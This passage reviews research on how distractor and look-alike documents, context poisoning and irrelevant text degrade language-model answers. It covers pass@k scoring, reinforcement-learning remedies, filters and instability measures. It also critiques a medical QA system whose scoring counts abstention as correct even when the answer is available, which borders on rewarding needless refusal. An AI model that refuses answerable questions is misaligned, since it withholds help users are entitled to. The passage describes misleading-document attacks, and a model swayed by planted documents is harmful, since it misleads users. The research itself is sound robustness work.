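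The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the fall in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmonic mean over all 11 datasets. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest scores, and most of this drop comes from a retail customer-service task where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell by about 45%.

### Could anyone still answer the questions?

Unlike Jia and Liang, Lee and colleagues report no human scores. They used a language model to check that a distractor neither changed the question nor gave away the answer, and removed 2.7% of the items. In their instructions to the model, they call the distractor an "incorrect option" and ask whether it is the same type of thing as the answer, such as a date for a date. These instructions suit a multiple-choice option better than a long document.

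One published example uses a SealQA question about who holds the record for the most Grammy wins for album of the year. The look-alike text includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most, with four, and an article that credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five. As a distractor, the article supplies the recorded answer if that answer is Ghenea, but contradicts it if the answer is Swift.

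gpt-oss-120b got 72.4% on MultihopRAG with the look-alikes, so most of those questions probably remained answerable, unless the model already knew many of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's much worse result is harder to explain. The two models that held up, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, were also the only two that Lee and colleagues ran through an outside hosting service, Together AI, so a difference in set-up could have contributed. In Yun and colleagues' rewritten version of MuSiQue, misleading paragraphs lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by only about five points.

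The scoring method makes the large losses more surprising and the small ones less reassuring. Instead of ordinary accuracy, Lee and colleagues used pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. They set *k* to 8 for benchmarks that did not already use this measure, which presumably includes MultihopRAG and MuSiQue. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try, its expected score on that question is

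1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

A model that answers a question correctly half the time has a 99.6% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, so pass@8 would barely change if unrelated documents cut its accuracy from 90% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.0% with look-alike documents, so it would be expected to fail all eight attempts on about two-thirds of the MultihopRAG questions. Occasional confusion would not cause that many failures. Something in the documents must have consistently led it to another answer, or the evidence it needed was missing or unusable.

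### Training and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models. They gave the models more detailed instructions, fine-tuned them on questions with distractors, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, and the other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information, as judged by a second model. Each cell gives the score with look-alike documents on MultihopRAG, then on MuSiQue.

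| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 / 17.5 | 26.0 / 8.1 | 61.0 / 46.5 |
| Instructions | 31.0 / 22.0 | 25.0 / 13.1 | 64.0 / 52.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.0 / 16.2 | 17.0 / 7.1 | 38.6 / 22.9 |
| Reward for the answer | 28.0 / 22.4 | 47.0 / 34.3 | 63.3 / 50.3 |
| Reward for answer and evidence | 32.0 / 20.5 | 45.0 / 30.3 | 65.3 / 51.9 |

Fine-tuning made every score in the table worse. Reinforcement learning helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B a great deal and the Qwen models only a little. Lee and colleagues report that adding a reward for evidence consistently worked better than rewarding answers alone. This is true of the averages over 11 datasets, but with look-alike documents on the three retrieval datasets, adding the evidence reward did better in only five of nine comparisons.

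The gains for Qwen3-30B are also small compared with an unexplained difference in its starting score. Before training, it scored 61.0 on MultihopRAG with look-alikes in this experiment but 28.0 in the main one. The paper's appendix lists the same model version for both experiments, so the settings may have differed.

The researchers also examined whether longer reasoning helps a model reject a distractor. They collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer answers to MuSiQue questions tended to be more accurate. With look-alike distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in the comparison. The models also wrote more and were less accurate when a distractor was more similar to the question.

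The comparison uses several answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the pattern. But a model may write more because it is already confused. To find out whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers would have to vary how much a model reasons and hold everything else fixed.

### Removing distractors before answering

Older distractors that were not specially written can still cause trouble. In *Bactrainus*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on HotpotQA questions, giving them either only the sentences needed for the answer or all the candidate paragraphs, normally ten. Both models did worse with the full set, losing 17.3 to 21.4 F1 points. Part of this loss may come from having to find and connect the right sentences in a longer text, since the full set also includes the rest of the useful paragraphs.

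Barati and colleagues then trained separate models to select paragraphs, select sentences and write the answer. Their best system scored 89.0 F1, compared with about 80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests by Yun and colleagues. The trained system had an advantage because it learned from HotpotQA's 90,447 training questions, and it may have picked up the dataset's shortcuts as well as a better way to find evidence.

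A system can also refuse to answer when its documents look unreliable. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) altered retrieved documents in three ways. For a question about the world's tallest building, a conflicting document might name Taipei 101, and a negated one might say that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest. The third kind describes a different subject in similar terms, much as AddSent's sentences do.

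Won and colleagues tested an ordinary language model on 57 medical questions. It answered 20 correctly from the original documents and 13 after they changed one document to support a different answer. When the changed document instead denied the correct answer, while still naming it, the model got 28 right. They suggest that the model relied on shared words and its own knowledge instead of working out what the document meant.

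Their remedy is a small encoder model that inspects the documents and makes the system abstain if it detects misleading evidence. Otherwise, a language model with 8 billion parameters answers or abstains for lack of evidence. The researchers trained the filter only on conflicting documents, but it also detected many of the other two kinds. On 491 medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for an earlier system that could abstain. It attempted 86.2% of the answerable questions and got 46.0% of those right, compared with 91.4% and 50.9% for the earlier system.

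The scoring rewards this caution by counting abstention as correct whenever a misleading document is present, even if another document contains the answer. That is sensible when two medical sources contradict each other and the system has no way to choose. It is harder to defend when the misleading document is about something else and contradicts nothing. A careful reader could answer in that case, so a refusal would be an error on Jia and Liang's test. The filter therefore makes the system safer, but the results don't show that the system can find the answer when a distractor is present.

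Similar names may be a smaller problem for newer models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on sets of 300 records, some with names resembling the one in the question. It reports that leading models handled the similar names well. But the names were not very similar, and their overlap averaged 0.32 on a scale where 1 means the same letter sequences. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, so the hardest items may be missing from its results.

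### Irrelevant text and flips hidden by the average

At the far end of the scale is text that doesn't resemble an answer at all. Its effects can go in either direction, and *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of distractor documents, cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. Gains and losses can then cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without some irrelevant text, with these invented results:

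| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Wrong without the text | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, although 17 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A company that saw only the averages might conclude that the text made almost no difference.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this effect in eight models by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. This isolates the effect of text that can't contain evidence, though it doesn't test reading comprehension because the questions have no passage.

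A model may change its answer by chance even if the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers to question *i*. For *N* questions,

average change = (1/*N*) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|

If each answer in the invented example never varied, the average change would be (8 − 9)/100, or −1 point, and the instability would be (8 + 9)/100, or 17 points. The researchers also averaged the drop over the 10% of questions with the largest losses. The MMLU-Pro results below are in percentage points, except for the first column. The last two columns subtract an estimate of the changes that chance alone would produce.

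| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Average change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
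| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but it lost nearly 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Among the models that ran without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest overall, and its average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests. With a little reasoning, gpt-oss-120b was steadier than GPT-5.5 on three of the four. The extra text changed a few averages more, lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, by 5.9 points and raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's on the science test GPQA by 8.5.

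"Flip" slightly overstates many of these changes. A model that goes from 18 right answers in 20 to 13 has become less reliable on that question but still usually answers it correctly. Chance accounts for much of the raw variation, including nearly half of GPT-5.5's on MMLU-Pro. But when the researchers split each model's trials at random, the two halves largely agreed on which questions had changed, so the rest is not just noise. Different models had trouble with different questions. The correlation between models was about zero on MMLU-Pro, so a developer can't use one model's failures to predict another's.

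More natural text had similar effects. Zhang and colleagues found that random webpages and unrelated question-answer pairs both made GPT-5.4 unstable. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect on some models.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with no reasoning, or the least that a model allowed. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low greatly reduced both instability and the worst losses, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. Lee and colleagues found that longer answers were worse, but they sorted answers by length after the fact instead of changing the amount of reasoning, so the two findings may not conflict. Made-up words also give a model no rival answer, so extra reasoning may help with them and still fail against a convincing false document.

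Average scores on reading tests could also stay the same while individual answers change. Mixtral scored 58.0 F1 both with and without the distractor paragraphs from Jiang and Bansal, and Bhuiya and colleagues took such results as a sign that simple word overlap no longer misled language models. The averages can't show whether Mixtral gave the same answers both times or did worse on some questions and better on others.
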